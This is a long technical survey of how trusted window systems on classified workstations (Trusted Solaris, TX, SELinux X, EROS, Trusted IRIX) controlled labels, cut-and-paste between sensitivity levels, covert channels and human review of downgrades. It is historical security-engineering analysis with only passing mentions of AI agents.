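The user also has to know which label she is typing into. The requirements for the workstations called for a visible label on every top-level window, which programs must not be able to forge, and a clear sign of which window had the focus. Labels on frames cannot meet the requirement alone because, as Shapiro and colleagues note, a program can always draw a fake inside its own window. A program running at CONFIDENTIAL A could draw a convincing picture of a second window, with a frame marked SECRET B, and wait for the analyst to type into it. The window system would treat this as normal drawing, because the program is drawing only in its own window.

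Trusted Solaris therefore reserved a strip of the screen, called the trusted stripe, that ordinary programs could not draw on. The stripe displayed the label of the window with the focus, and a symbol whenever the user was interacting with the trusted computing base. If she were using the fake window, the stripe would display CONFIDENTIAL A. This protects her only if she looks at the stripe before typing.

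One limit of these rules is that they don't protect a user's programs from each other when they run at the same label. If a SECRET B document contains a hostile macro, the macro can read the user's keystrokes in every other SECRET B window. This doesn't violate the labels, because programs at the same label may exchange data, but the user may not have meant these programs to. Shapiro and colleagues criticize the whole compartmented mode effort for giving almost no attention to attacks of this kind.

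The other limit is that in Trusted Solaris 8, the information label of every window was always ADMIN_LOW, a label that all others dominate. The floating label therefore no longer tracked the sensitivity of the data in a window.

### TX: an ordinary server for each label

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded TRW's prototype, TX. Epstein, McHugh and colleagues (1993) designed it to meet the architectural requirements of class B3, two grades above the workstations' B1 and one below the top. An X server is too large and complex for the checking that B3 requires.

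TX avoids this problem by not trusting the X server. It runs an ordinary server for each sensitivity label in use, so an analyst with windows at CONFIDENTIAL A, SECRET B and SECRET A B has three servers running. Each server handles only one label, so it can follow the normal rules. A relatively small amount of trusted code handles whatever involves more than one label, such as putting all the windows on one screen with the right labels, sending each keystroke to the right server, and moving pasted data between servers.

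The hostile CONFIDENTIAL A program can still use every trick described above, but only on other CONFIDENTIAL A programs, because no others are connected to its server. Even if it exploits a programming error to take full control of the server, it gains access to nothing at SECRET B. On Trusted Solaris, the same error would expose every window on the screen, because the server itself enforces the labels.

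TX applied the ordinary flow rule to pastes, so users could paste only from low windows to high ones. The eight labels in the table of dominance give 56 pairs of different source and destination labels, and TX would allow pasting in 19 of them. An analyst could paste CONFIDENTIAL A text into a SECRET A B window. She could not paste it back, even if she had changed nothing, and she could not paste between SECRET A and SECRET B in either direction. To combine text from those two, she would have to open a third window at SECRET A B and paste both into it.

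Under the upward-only rule, the user never has to approve a transfer, so nobody can trick her into approving a bad one, and the trusted code needs no approval dialog. But a TX user could not have used cut-and-paste to release a report to readers with lower clearances.

| | Trusted Solaris | TX |
|---|---|---|
| X server | one, modified and trusted | one for each label in use, ordinary and untrusted |
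| Assurance | B1 with additions | B3 architecture, with some evaluation steps skipped |
| Trusted window code | the whole X server and the window manager, among others | target of 30,000 lines |
| Existing X programs | run unmodified, but the server may refuse some requests | run on an ordinary server at their own label |
| Pasting between labels | up or down, if the user has authorization | up only |
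| Cost of one more label | more copies of properties and selections | another X server |

The difference in assurance is smaller than the difference in grades. In *Fifteen Years After TX*, Epstein recalls that TX ran as a trusted application on a prototype of Trusted Mach, a secure operating system, and that the team skipped some of the work a B3 evaluation would have required. TX showed that a window system could be designed to B3, but the workstations had B1 ratings that customers could rely on.

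There is no comparable line count for Trusted Solaris, but the size of X allows a rough comparison. Figures from Shapiro and colleagues imply that standard X11 had between 90,000 and 225,000 lines in 2004. If TX met its target, its trusted code was between about an eighth and a third of that size. On a workstation with a modified server, the trusted code included the whole server and the label checks the vendor had added.

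TX may also have had the advantage in compatibility. Few X programs are written to handle a refused request, and some freeze or crash when the server refuses one. On TX, a program at one label used an ordinary server, so it would meet no unusual refusals. The exception is a program that needs to see every window, such as a window manager, because each ordinary server has only one label's windows.

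### The SELinux study

Kilpatrick and colleagues wrote a design for the X window system on SELinux, the National Security Agency's version of Linux with mandatory controls. An SELinux label can describe a program's type, such as mail reader or web browser, as well as how secret its data is. An SELinux system therefore has many more labels than a typical classified workstation, and they do not form a simple order from low to high.

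The study started from the workstation requirements and kept the single trusted server. According to the study, a separate server for each label would give more assurance, but with so many labels it might use too much memory and processing power to be practical. The study also questioned whether it was practical to give every label a clearly distinguishable visual marking.

The biggest change was more detailed rules. Trusted Solaris compares two labels and applies the result to whole classes of object. The SELinux design has separate permissions for different operations, so a policy could let a program draw in a window but not copy from it. The design also sorts X's 36 event types into six groups, so a policy could let two programs exchange messages about the selection but not send each other keystrokes. To stop a program from using a window with no background to copy the window underneath,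 the server checks whether the program may copy from that window. If not, the server gives the new window a plain background.

Under the study's preferred approach, a program would not notice when it was refused access. Pasting highly sensitive text into a less sensitive program should behave as if the user had copied nothing, and a list of windows should omit those the program may not see. This keeps old programs running, although a user whose paste silently fails may not know why.

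The selection was the hardest part of the window system to cover with a security policy. The program that asks for a paste chooses the name of the property that will hold the text, so policy rules cannot identify the relevant properties by name. Kilpatrick and colleagues suggested that a trusted window manager could claim each new selection and put it in a specially labeled window, where the policy would control which programs could read it.

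They treated covert channels, the general assurance of the server, and X's extensions as out of scope. Extensions load into the server and run as part of it, so one careless extension could undo the checks.

Their design could not separate data inside a single program either. An office suite may have several documents with different labels open at once, but the server treats the suite as one client. Kilpatrick and colleagues expected that the suite itself would have to keep track of labels, and left the problem to future work. An AI agent's context window presents the same difficulty, because the texts in it are not in separate windows that a server could control.

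### The EROS window system

Shapiro and colleagues wrote a new window system instead of repairing X. They built it for EROS, a research operating system in which a program can do only what its unforgeable tokens permit. It has fewer than 4,500 lines of code, including two display drivers. They say this is a tenth of the size of earlier trusted window systems such as TX, but it is closer to a seventh of TX's 30,000-line target.

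Most of the saving comes from moving work out of the server. An X server contains code to draw lines, polygons and text. In the EROS system, each program draws its own window in memory that it shares with the server, and the server copies the finished pixels to the screen. The EROS server has one built-in font, for window titles. It has no code for networking or for checking users' identities, because other parts of the system do those jobs. By default, a program can neither see nor affect another program's windows, even if both belong to the same user.

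EROS also requires evidence that the user wants to paste. Keyboard shortcuts are easy because the server receives the keystroke before any program does. Menus are harder because the program draws them, and the server cannot identify which words mean "paste". A program therefore covers its menu item with an invisible paste window. When the mouse is over that window, the server displays a special cursor, and a click there counts as permission. The server ignores the click unless the cursor has been visible for a minimum time, so a hostile program cannot place a paste window under the mouse just as the user clicks. The same rule applies to cutting, because a program that could fake a cut could replace what the user was about to paste.

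The designers also found a leak in upward pasting that TX's rule alone does not address. Before an X program pastes, the sender normally offers a list of formats, such as plain text or an image, and the receiver picks the ones it wants. If the receiver is at SECRET and the sender at CONFIDENTIAL, that choice passes information from SECRET to CONFIDENTIAL, and two hostile programs could use a series of choices to leak a secret.

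In EROS, the sender writes the data once, in its own format, into a block of memory that the server then freezes. The server gives the receiver the block and a way to start a converter program that the sender supplied. The operating system prevents the converter from communicating with anything outside, so the receiver can ask it for any format without the sender finding out. A small leak remained because the sender could detect when the receiver released the memory, so the receiver could signal by choosing when to release it. The designers planned to close the leak by transferring ownership of the memory at the moment of the paste.

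To counter forged labels, the server draws a bright border around the focused window, dims the others, and reserves a band at the bottom of the screen for labels. While the user types a password into a trusted program, the server also tints every other window red.

Support for labels was mostly unfinished. The server called a function before each transfer between windows, but in 2004 that function allowed every transfer. The designers intended a separate trusted program to make the decision, which would keep the server small but add to the total amount of trusted code. They had not settled how to display labels for several levels at once. They claim that users lose nothing noticeable compared with X, but they had little evidence because few common applications ran on EROS. The only user test they report is a picture that one designer's four-year-old son drew in a paint program, and they call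 it inconclusive.

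## How cut-and-paste between labels was controlled

The window rules in Trusted Solaris would, on their own, stop every paste between labels, including upward ones. In X, a paste requires one program to write on another's window, and Kilpatrick and colleagues note that a policy against such writing disables cut-and-paste between the two programs. Pasting between labels needs a go-between exempt from the rules, which in Trusted Solaris was the Selection Manager.

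### One paste, step by step

Oracle's *Trusted Solaris User's Guide*, written for Trusted Solaris 7, takes new users through a paste from a text editor at [CONFIDENTIAL A B] to another at [SECRET A B]. The brackets mark sensitivity labels. With some detail added about what X does in the background, the paste goes as follows:

1. The analyst highlights a paragraph in the CONFIDENTIAL A B editor with the left mouse button. The editor registers as the selection's owner.
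2. She clicks the middle mouse button in the SECRET A B editor, which asks the X server for the selection. A menu command or a keyboard shortcut would do the same.
3. The Selection Manager intercepts the request and compares the labels. SECRET A B dominates CONFIDENTIAL A B, so the paste is an upgrade.
4. The Selection Manager checks whether the analyst's account has the authorization for upgrades. If not, the paste fails.
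5. The Selection Manager opens a confirmation dialog.
6. If she clicks OK, the paragraph appears in the SECRET A B editor. If she clicks Cancel, nothing moves.

Neither editor needs any changes for this. OpenIndiana tells developers that the Selection Manager appears by itself when a user attempts such a transfer.

The dialog contains:

- the reason that the transfer needs confirmation, which here is that it would raise the label of the data
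- the sensitivity label and owner of the source
- the sensitivity label and owner of the destination
- the type of the selected data, the type of the target, and the size in bytes
- the data itself, as text or in hexadecimal, unless the user hides it
- the time she has left to decide

Oracle does not list the name of the document the paragraph came from. The option to hide the data is for selections that would be unreadable on screen. Oracle warns that the choice carries over to later transfers, so an analyst who hides a picture's contents will not see the text of her next paste unless she changes the setting back.

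After the transfer, the paragraph is SECRET A B like everything else in that editor. If she pastes it back unchanged, the move counts as a downgrade, because the Selection Manager compares the labels of the two windows and does not track where the text has been.

### The rules in Trusted Extensions

The rules for Trusted Extensions are in Oracle's *Trusted Extensions Administrator's Procedures*. They cover both text that a user moves between windows and whole files that she moves between file managers:

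| Transfer | Text between windows | File between file managers |
|---|---|---|
| Paste, same label and same owner | no authorization needed | no authorization needed |
| Paste to a higher label | solaris.label.win.upgrade | solaris.label.file.upgrade |
| Paste to a lower label | solaris.label.win.downgrade | solaris.label.file.downgrade |
| Paste to a different label and a different owner | same authorization as for one owner | same authorization as for one owner |
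| Drag and drop, same label and same owner | no authorization needed | no authorization needed |
| Drag and drop to a different label | not possible | same authorization as for pasting the file |

By default, users can paste only within one label. Because the authorizations are separate, a site can let someone upgrade text but not downgrade it, or relabel whole files but not parts of them. Each authorization specifies a direction but not which labels it covers. If a site grants solaris.label.win.downgrade to an analyst so she can move text from SECRET A B to SECRET A, these rules don't stop her from using it for any other downgrade between labels at which she may work.

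The rules for pasting between labels are the same whoever owns the windows. They have no entry for pasting between two users' windows at the same label, although the older Trusted Solaris guide treats a difference in owner, like a difference in label, as a reason to ask for confirmation.

Two labels are disjoint when neither dominates the other, as with SECRET A and SECRET B. Oracle's manual page for *sel_config*, the file that controls the dialog, lists separate settings for upgrades, downgrades and disjoint labels, but the rules specify no authorization for disjoint ones. A paste from SECRET A to SECRET B exposes the text to people without approval for A, so it ought to need at least the downgrade authorization. If a site with four classifications and ten compartments used every combination, 93 percent of the pairs of labels would be disjoint.

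Trusted Extensions kept each label in its own zone, an isolated environment within one operating system. Besides having an authorization, the user had to log in to a session that allowed several labels, and the administrator had to set the zone to permit relabelling. Oracle's *Trusted Extensions User's Guide* (2017) still gave the procedure, so this approach lasted at least two decades after the intelligence agencies' original programme.

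### Transfers without a dialog

A user of Trusted Extensions had 120 seconds to confirm a transfer in a dialog. A site could change the timer, and an administrator could remove the dialog in several ways.

The sel_config file has one line for each relationship between labels, with the value n or y. With n, the default, the dialog appears. With y, the system confirms the transfer without asking the user. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Administrator's Procedures* describes a version of the file for Trusted Solaris 8 that also has a line for equal labels. A site could presumably use that line to require confirmation even when the label stayed the same.

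A line in sel_config applies to everyone on the system. An administrator could exempt one person by granting solaris.label.win.noview in addition to the upgrade or downgrade authorization. An administrator could also exempt one program by giving it the win_selection privilege, which lets it move data between windows without going through the Selection Manager.

A single paste can produce several requests. The receiving program may request the selection's available formats, then its length in bytes, and then the text, and the Selection Manager would stop for approval each time. To reduce the number of dialogs, an administrator could use the automatic reply setting to list types of request that the Selection Manager should answer without a dialog. Oracle's sample list covers the available formats, the length, and two kinds of data that programs need to animate a drag. These replies describe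 the selection but do not include its contents.

Even a description of the selection can leak information on a downgrade. A hostile SECRET program could claim ownership of the selection and send the number 83 by making it 83 bytes long. If the user is authorized to downgrade and automatic reply covers lengths, a CONFIDENTIAL program that requests the length seems to receive it without a dialog appearing. The two programs could repeat this any number of times. This is an inference from the manual page, not a recorded attack, and an administrator could prevent it by leaving the length off the automatic-reply list.

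### Keeping the approved text and the delivered text the same

A dialog that displays the text is useful only if the same text is then pasted. Otherwise, a hostile sending program could supply a harmless sentence for the user to read and substitute a secret one after she clicks OK.

Cut-and-paste was easier to secure on window systems where one central program did the copying. IBM's Mark Carson described such a workstation in 1987. X, however, left the copying to ordinary programs. Picciotto, who had worked on MITRE's prototype, addressed this problem in 1991 in *Towards Trusted Cut and Paste in the X Window System*. Kilpatrick and colleagues describe the early designs for X as using a trusted server to handle all paste requests and limit what the two programs involved can communicate.

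Carson, Ranganathan and colleagues give the fullest account of such a server in *Integrity mechanism for data transfer in a windowing system* (1996), a US patent that IBM applied for in 1994. They also call it a Selection Manager. When a program asks for the selection, the X server forwards the request to the Selection Manager, together with the labels and owners of both programs. The Selection Manager compares the labels, checks that the user may make the transfer, and asks her to confirm the change of label. It then creates a window of its own at the sending program's label and asks that program to deliver the text there. To the sending program, this looks like any other paste request, so existing programs work unmodified.

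As soon as the text arrives, the Selection Manager takes ownership of it, and the sending program can no longer change it. The user can then read the text and cancel the transfer or correct the information label. If she approves, the Selection Manager passes the text to the receiving window without making a second copy.

For downgrades, the workstation requirements called for a copy of the text in the audit trail, the system's log of security events. When an approved transfer must be logged, IBM's Selection Manager does not release the text until the audit software has finished recording it. The Selection Manager also logs refusals and cancelled transfers, but by default it does not log pastes within one label.

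In IBM's design, the user approves the change of label before the text arrives and reads the text in a later dialog about its information label, whereas the Trusted Solaris dialog combined the two steps. A site could turn off the later dialog to save its users the trouble, but they would then apparently approve downgrades without seeing the text.

Carson and colleagues criticize SecureWare's workstation, which handled pastes in the window manager. They write that this method worked only for certain types of data, and that a program could receive the text before the user approved it or change it afterward. IBM was a competitor and was applying for a patent, so it had reasons to stress these faults. But the faults are specific enough that any design with a confirmation dialog should be checked for them.

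Later programs also caused trouble for this kind of go-between. Ted Toth, who was working on a multilevel version of Linux, reported in *trusted X and cut&paste* (2007) that a common terminal program used X selections in ways that earlier selection managers had not supported. He suspected that more such problems would follow, and thought it impractical to patch every application.

### Why an upgrade also needed permission

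Pasting from CONFIDENTIAL A B to SECRET A B does not break the rule against writing down. According to Carson and colleagues, the workstation requirements allowed every user to make such an upgrade and reserved downgrades for privileged users. The system only had to make sure the user knew the label was changing. Trusted Solaris was stricter and required an authorization for upgrades too. Oracle gives no reason for this rule, but the way X moves a selection suggests some.

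When a program pastes text from a lower label, the text moves up but the request for it moves down. In ordinary X, the receiving program chooses the window number and property name that the request contains. A hostile SECRET program could encode one character per request by choosing among 256 property names, and a hostile CONFIDENTIAL program that owned the selection could read it. IBM's design prevents this by giving the sending program the Selection Manager's window number and property instead. Similarly, if a program asks who owns the selection and the owner has a higher label, the X server replies that nobody does.

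The sending program still has to know which format to supply, so the receiving program's choice of format can signal down to it during an upgrade, as the designers of EROS later noted. A confirmation dialog slows this signal to the speed at which a person clicks OK, but does not remove it. A site might confirm upgrades automatically because nothing secret seems to move down, but this would let a hostile SECRET program make thousands of requests that nobody sees.

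The pasted text can also be dangerous. If an analyst copies a line from a CONFIDENTIAL document into a SECRET command window, the line may contain a command that the window runs with SECRET permissions. Sensitivity labels don't prevent this, because they are meant to keep secrets from leaking and don't indicate whether incoming data is safe. Displaying the text in the dialog gives her a chance to notice the command.

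Upgrades are also hard to reverse for a user who lacks the downgrade authorization. If she pastes a CONFIDENTIAL paragraph into a SECRET report and improves it, she cannot paste the improved version back into a CONFIDENTIAL file. If she cut the paragraph from the CONFIDENTIAL file, the SECRET copy may be the only one left. Careless upgrading would produce the overclassified documents that the workstations were supposed to prevent.

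### Why text had tighter rules than files

Oracle notes that the rules for relabelling a selection are stricter than those for a file, again without saying why. In the table of rules, the two differ only for drag-and-drop. A user with the right authorization can drag a file from a CONFIDENTIAL file manager to a SECRET one, but nobody can drag selected text between editors at those labels.

One likely explanation is that different software handles the two cases. A file moves between two copies of the file manager, which is part of the vendor's system. OpenIndiana lists the File Manager as one of the programs that handle transfers for their own drop areas. A file also has a stored label and fixed contents, so the system can identify what it is moving before the move begins. A selection exists only while some program offers to supply it, and any program can do so.

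Dragging is also harder to control than pasting. A user picks the destination of a paste with a single click, but during a drag the pointer may cross several windows before she releases the button. Programs expect to be told when this happens so that they can respond, for instance by highlighting where the data would land. Two programs at different labels could therefore exchange signals before she had chosen a destination. Sun avoided the problem by requiring both ends of a drag to have the same label and owner.

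Shapiro and colleagues found a less restrictive solution for EROS. Once the source program declares that a mouse movement is a drag, the server notifies only those windows under the pointer that the policy allows to receive the data. A hostile program could still learn something from these notices, but the designers did not consider the leak significant because the notices arrive no faster than the user moves the mouse.

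### Trusted IRIX and other variants

Silicon Graphics (SGI) used a simpler rule in its Trusted IRIX/CMW workstation. SGI's *Understanding System Access* states that the window manager and X server refuse a paste unless the destination window's label dominates the source's. The guide describes no authorization for pasting downward. TRW's TX prototype, as Epstein described it, had the same upward-only rule.

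SGI's labels also covered reliability. *Introduction to Trusted IRIX/CMW* explains that each label has a sensitivity part, for how secret the data is, and an integrity part, for how reliable it is. An administrator could define up to 256 grades of reliability, from rumour to confirmed fact. SGI said the integrity part was meant to keep highly trusted users away from files and programs that were not fully secure. If the paste rule compared both parts of the label, it would have stopped an analyst from pasting text of doubtful origin into a command window that accepted only reliable data. This would have dealt with the hostile command in the upgrade example, which a sensitivity label cannot detect.

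On Trusted IRIX, too, programs could get around the paste rule. Programs that used OpenGL, a common graphics library, drew through hardware that other programs could also read, so a program could capture the screen regardless of labels. SGI therefore blocked OpenGL programs by default. A user could allow them with a button in the trusted path window, but only at her login label.

| | Upgrade | Downgrade | Disjoint labels |
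|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Extensions | authorization and confirmation | separate authorization and confirmation | has its own setting for confirmation, but no authorization of its own |
| IBM patent | every user, after confirming | privileged users, after confirming | not among the cases in its flow chart |
| Trusted IRIX/CMW | allowed | refused | refused |
| TX | allowed | refused | refused |

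The IBM row gives the standard settings, which an administrator could change. Carson and colleagues are inconsistent about what happens when a site turns upgrades off. In their walk through the flow chart, the user sees a warning and can click OK to continue, but in their summary the Selection Manager refuses the transfer and logs it.

### Only the user's own gesture may start a transfer

In March 1991, in the Usenet discussion *Unix security additions*, John Haugh argued that a ban on pasting downward seemed arbitrary if the user had the authority to downgrade. He wrote that a site must trust its people eventually, and that a user may already read a higher window and type what she sees into a lower one. Barry Margolin of Thinking Machines, a computer maker, replied that a site can trust its people without trusting the software they run. If a user can paste downward by hand, a Trojan horse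 can imitate her actions and downgrade a document without her noticing.

Margolin thought sites might relax the ban if pasting used a trusted path that other software could not imitate, even though that would put much of the window system into the trusted computing base. He also wanted the audit trail to record every such transfer, but expected the logs to be hard to use because copied text does not usually include its document's name. IBM's log entries, which record the text and identify both windows, would help an investigator but would still lack the document's name.

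His reply rests on the principle that data should move between programs only when the user has done something to move it. Ordinary X does not follow this principle, but Shapiro and colleagues made it a design rule for EROS. An X server announces each new selection to every program that has registered an interest, whereas the EROS server sends nothing to the destination until it can trace the transfer to the user's keystroke or click. It also traces cuts to a user action, because the user has to know where the data comes from as well as where it goes. Even when the user has authorized a transfer, the mandatory label policy must also permit it.

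In Trusted Solaris, the main evidence that a person wanted the transfer comes later, when the user clicks OK in the confirmation dialog. If a hostile program requests the selection without a paste, the user sees an unexpected dialog and can cancel it. Every exemption from the dialog removes that evidence. Suppose an analyst has both the downgrade authorization and solaris.label.win.noview, and she highlights a SECRET sentence to move it within the same document. If a hostile CONFIDENTIAL program then requests the selection, the checks Oracle describes would let the program have the sentence without showing a dialog, because she has the necessary authorization, even though she never decided to downgrade it.

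EROS would block that request because no click or keystroke accompanies it. But a real click or keystroke can still deliver the wrong text. If a user highlights a harmless sentence in a hostile editor and pastes it, the editor can supply a secret paragraph instead. The server can trace the paste to her click, and nothing requires her to look at the paragraph before it arrives. The Trusted Solaris dialog would show it to her first, as would an approval prompt in agent software that displays the exact data an agent is about to send. Either one protects her only if she reads the text.

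## What a person could check before moving data to a lower label

A user who reads the text in a confirmation dialog still has to decide whether it is safe to release, and military staff face that decision constantly. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* describes how intelligence systems identify a target, planners assemble a mission, and tactical units carry it out with help from support and maintenance staff. Each group tends to work at a lower security level than the one before, so information has to move to lower levels, which the rule against writing down forbids.

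### The retyping argument

Haugh and Margolin's dispute about downward pasting came from the Usenet discussion in which Flax announced Apple's workstation. David Newall had started it by joking that if users could not paste sensitive text into a non-secure window, presumably they could not type there either. Haugh thought the ban arbitrary for the same reason and added that notepads and desk blotters have no labels. But he conceded that sites should not freely grant the authority to downgrade, so the ban might have some merit.

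Haugh's premise is correct. Marcus Ranum, who worked for Digital, agreed that retyping was outside the scope of the software, and said he could also memorize a document and sing it in a bar. But the ban still limits how much a thief can take, which Ranum understood to be part of its purpose. At 50 words a minute, retyping a 30,000-word report takes ten hours, while pasting takes seconds. For a short secret, such as an informant's name, the ban makes almost no difference.

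Margolin's objection that software can imitate the user is a stronger defence of the ban. Suppose a hostile macro is running in an analyst's SECRET editor. Trusted Solaris's window rules stop the macro from sending keystrokes to a CONFIDENTIAL window, so if SECRET text is typed there, a person decided to put it there. A paste is not evidence of such a decision unless the user confirmed it in a way that no program can imitate. On ordinary X, programs can forge keystrokes, so typing would not be evidence either, and banning only pasting would be arbitrary.

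Once an authorized user has to confirm each paste through a trusted path, the remaining difference between pasting and retyping is what gets transferred. Retyping transfers only characters that the user has seen and chosen to type, whereas a paste transfers whatever the program supplies, including anything that does not show on the screen. Retyping is slower but safer in this respect. A hostile program could still alter a figure on the screen for the user to copy, but it could send very little that way.

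Ranum believed that Digital's own workstation instead allowed the paste and raised the receiving document's label to match the source. Nobody then has to judge whether the text is safe to move to a lower label. But if an analyst pastes one SECRET sentence into a CONFIDENTIAL report, the readers she was writing for can no longer open it if they are cleared only for CONFIDENTIAL.

### What the reviewer sees and does not see

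The "sanitization problem," as Cryptosmith calls it, is to remove everything above SECRET from a TOP SECRET document so that SECRET users can read the rest. A person doing this by eye has to see everything in the document and recognize which parts are sensitive.

Programs often hide data from their users. A Microsoft Word file, for instance, can contain a lot of text that its owner tried to remove. Suppose an analyst deletes two paragraphs from a TOP SECRET report, reads the rest, finds nothing above SECRET and lowers the file's label. The two paragraphs may still be in the file, where a reader with the right tool could recover them. Pasting the remaining text into a new document may not remove them either, because cut-and-paste can sometimes carry deleted text from one Word file to another. The Trusted Solaris dialog could show a selection in hexadecimal, but few users could spot a deleted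 sentence that way. A site can reduce the problem by letting only plain text move to a lower label, but this loses layout and pictures.

An image can be unsafe to downgrade even when nobody has deleted anything from it. Kurak and McHugh (1992), in *A cautionary note on image downgrading*, found that a person cannot reliably tell by looking whether an image is safe.

Even a short passage of plain text can mislead a reviewer who sees all of it. In the earlier example of troop locations, someone who approves the thousandth soldier's location sees one harmless line. The dialog does not show the 999 lines already moved to the lower label, perhaps with other people's approval. It also omits the name of the source document, so she may not remember where the text came from. On workstations with information labels, the label could help her remember which compartments might be involved. But the label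 was often too high, and hostile programs could make it too low.

She also needs to know why the text is sensitive. The same sentence giving a meeting's date may be harmless if the date came from a newspaper and highly sensitive if only one informant could have known it. An analyst who wrote the report probably knows where the date came from, but a security officer who reviews it for her may not.

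### The editor that cut Top Secret down to Secret

Security engineers often give the example of a trusted word processor that helps an intelligence analyst edit a TOP SECRET document down to SECRET. It must be one of the few programs exempt from the rule against writing data to a lower label, because it reads the TOP SECRET original and writes a SECRET file.

Bell and LaPadula's model describes an operation by the labels of the program and the file and by whether the program reads or writes. It does not represent the text in the file. Suppose one editor removes the sensitive paragraphs from a TOP SECRET document and saves the rest as SECRET, while a faulty editor saves the whole document as SECRET. Both read a TOP SECRET file and write a SECRET one, so the model cannot distinguish them. A proof based only on the model therefore cannot show that an editor is safe.

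John McLean exposed a related gap with an imaginary computer called System Z, whose users can ask the administrator to lower the label of any file temporarily. A user with a low clearance can then read any secret on the machine without breaking either of the model's rules, because the file has a low label when he opens it. David Bell objected that changing a label was not a valid operation in the model. McLean answered that the model did not explicitly say so.

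Designers closed the gap with a rule called tranquility. Strong tranquility forbids label changes while the system is running, so nobody can downgrade a file by changing its label. Weak tranquility allows label changes that don't violate the site's security policy. An analyst who needs to release a report needs the weak form or an exempt program. Either way, the site has to decide when a document can have a lower label.

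### Why no automatic test followed

According to Cryptosmith, it is often impossible in practice to build a tool that identifies the sensitivity of unmarked text. Telling more sensitive information from less sensitive takes some intelligence, even when the classifying authorities have tried to make the difference obvious. As of October 2026, language models read text far better than any tool of the 1990s, but a model that sees only a paragraph still lacks information about the paragraph's source and earlier releases.

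On a system-high computer, an automatic test for whether data can move to a lower label has to rely on some feature of the data, such as a marking on each paragraph or a fixed format, and hostile software on the computer could have created that feature. If the test releases every paragraph marked UNCLASSIFIED, the software can get a secret paragraph released by changing its marking. Everything on the computer therefore keeps the highest label until a reliable person has reviewed it, though that person can also make mistakes.

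The mail guard, a computer that passes messages between networks at different levels, came closest to automatic release. Smith (2014) describes one that Secure Computing Corporation developed for its Secure Network Server. Each site sets its policy as a series of tests on message contents, and the guard passes or stops each message based on the results.

The guard uses type enforcement, a form of mandatory access control that assigns programs to domains and data to types, and specifies which domains may use which types. Designers can use it to build a pipeline in which one program receives a message, a second tests it, and a third sends it on. The rules let each program exchange data only with its neighbours, so an attacker who takes over the receiving program still cannot bypass the test.

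This gives a site good reason to believe that every message goes through its tests, but not that the tests catch the right messages. For example, a test that looks for an operation's codeword will pass a message that describes the operation without using the codeword.

Formal proofs of downgrading programs have a similar limit. *A Security Reclassifier for a Local Area Network* (Akyildiz and Benson, 1990) presents the design of a program that lowers the labels of files and distributes them, and uses a formal model to demonstrate that the design is correct. Such a proof can show that a program releases only the files that a stated rule allows, but it assumes that the rule, or the person who approved a file, was right about the contents.

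### What review does achieve

Some defence officials called multilevel devices "felony boxes", because a malfunction could break the secrecy laws automatically. Human review at least ensures that a person makes the decision. Wiseman and Whittaker explain why that was worth having in *A New Strategy For Cots In Classified Systems*, which describes a strategy for the UK Ministry of Defence to use ordinary commercial software on classified networks. They nevertheless considered attempts to police flows from high systems to low ones ineffective, because the information in a piece of data is very hard to assess, even for people, who are also expensive.

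Their strategy nevertheless required a human user to approve every export from one security domain to another, through a mechanism that software could not bypass. These positions are consistent, because approving an export is different from judging its content. A user may not know whether every sentence in a document is safe, but she knows whether she meant to send it. If a hostile program tries to mail the document, she sees a request she did not expect. Wiseman and Whittaker add that the request has to make sense in terms of her work. She can judge whether an email should go to a particular person, but not whether a network packet should leave the computer.

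The prototype Purple Penelope added labels to Windows NT and moved the check from the paste to the export. A user could change the label on her clipboard at any time by clicking on it, and could relabel files in her private store, which nobody else could read. When she copied a file to the shared store, she had to confirm the export and its label in a dialog that other programs could not imitate, so a program that had secretly lowered the label would risk discovery.

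Confirming an export does less to prevent honest mistakes, because the user meant to send the document. The prototype relied on comparing labels to catch such mistakes. Suppose an analyst sends a NOFORN report to a mailing list without knowing that a foreign officer is on it. The software compares the report's label with the clearance of each person on the list and rejects the message. The check needs accurate labels, since a label that is too low gives no protection and one that is too high blocks legitimate mail. Wiseman and Whittaker therefore wanted users to be able to raise and lower labels easily.

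None of this stops a traitor, who will simply click OK. Ranum thought that the logs would help to prosecute him, by showing that he had a TOP SECRET and an unclassified document open at the same time. Wiseman and Whittaker give an example of how little such a log may prove. A conventional B1 operating system can record the names of the files that a program opens, relabels, prints and deletes, but not their contents. The same entries then fit two very different days:

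| Log entry | Honest user | Traitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30, word processor opens Plans.doc at Secret | reads the plans | reads the plans and copies them to the clipboard |
| 16:50, word processor saves Expenses.doc at Secret | writes an expenses claim | pastes the plans into a new document |
| 16:52, user downgrades Expenses.doc to Unclassified | corrects a label that is too high | removes the label from the plans |
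| 16:53, user prints Expenses.doc | prints the claim | prints the plans |
| 16:54, user deletes Expenses.doc | tidies up | destroys the evidence |

The honest user's claim is labeled Secret only because the same word processor had opened the plans that morning. This kind of label creep makes harmless downgrades routine, so the traitor's downgrade looks like one of them.

Wiseman and Whittaker write that in practice the records of downgrades do not include the data itself. The compartmented mode requirements were better, at least for text that users pasted downward, because they called for a copy in the audit trail. An investigator with a copy could see at once whether the document contained expenses or plans. Wiseman and Whittaker suggested keeping every printed document and email for the same purpose, and Purple Penelope kept a copy of every shared file that a user deleted.

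A record is also fair evidence against a person only if no program could have acted in her name. Approval through a trusted path largely answers Margolin's objection, since the log then shows a decision she made herself. The log is weaker evidence when the file contains hidden text, because she may have approved the document without being able to see the paragraph that caused the harm.

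## What users and sites did with these systems

An audit trail of pastes between labels would show how often analysts on a compartmented mode workstation moved text to a lower label, how quickly they clicked OK and how many transfers they cancelled, but no site appears to have published one. Vendors' manuals are good evidence of which features a company built and later removed, because customers had to work from them. Most of the other evidence comes from designers' recollections years later. The designers were there at the time, but they were also explaining what became of their own work.

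### The missing user studies

MITRE's 1987 and 1990 reports on the prototype and the requirements that came out of it deal with whether engineers could build such a machine and run existing software on it. Neumann (2024), in *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)*, a retrospective from the research institute SRI, mentions that Gary Huber of MITRE later evaluated five commercial products. Huber judged the machines against a security standard, so his evaluation provides little information about the people working on them.

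One paper from the period, Epstein and Pascale's *User interface for a high assurance, windowing system* (1993), does cover the part of such a system that users see. Epstein and Pascale had both worked on TX, TRW's window system with a separate server for each label. But TX was a research prototype, and Epstein still described it that way in his retrospective fifteen years later, so they would have had no customer sites where they could watch analysts work.

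The DIA's later programme for viewing several networks from one PC was called the DoDIIS Trusted Workstation, after the Defense Department's intelligence information system. The trade press credited it with saving hardware and smoothing the analysts' workflow. The hardware saving is easy to believe, since one machine replaces several. Confirming the smoother workflow would require timings from before and after, and none seem to be public.

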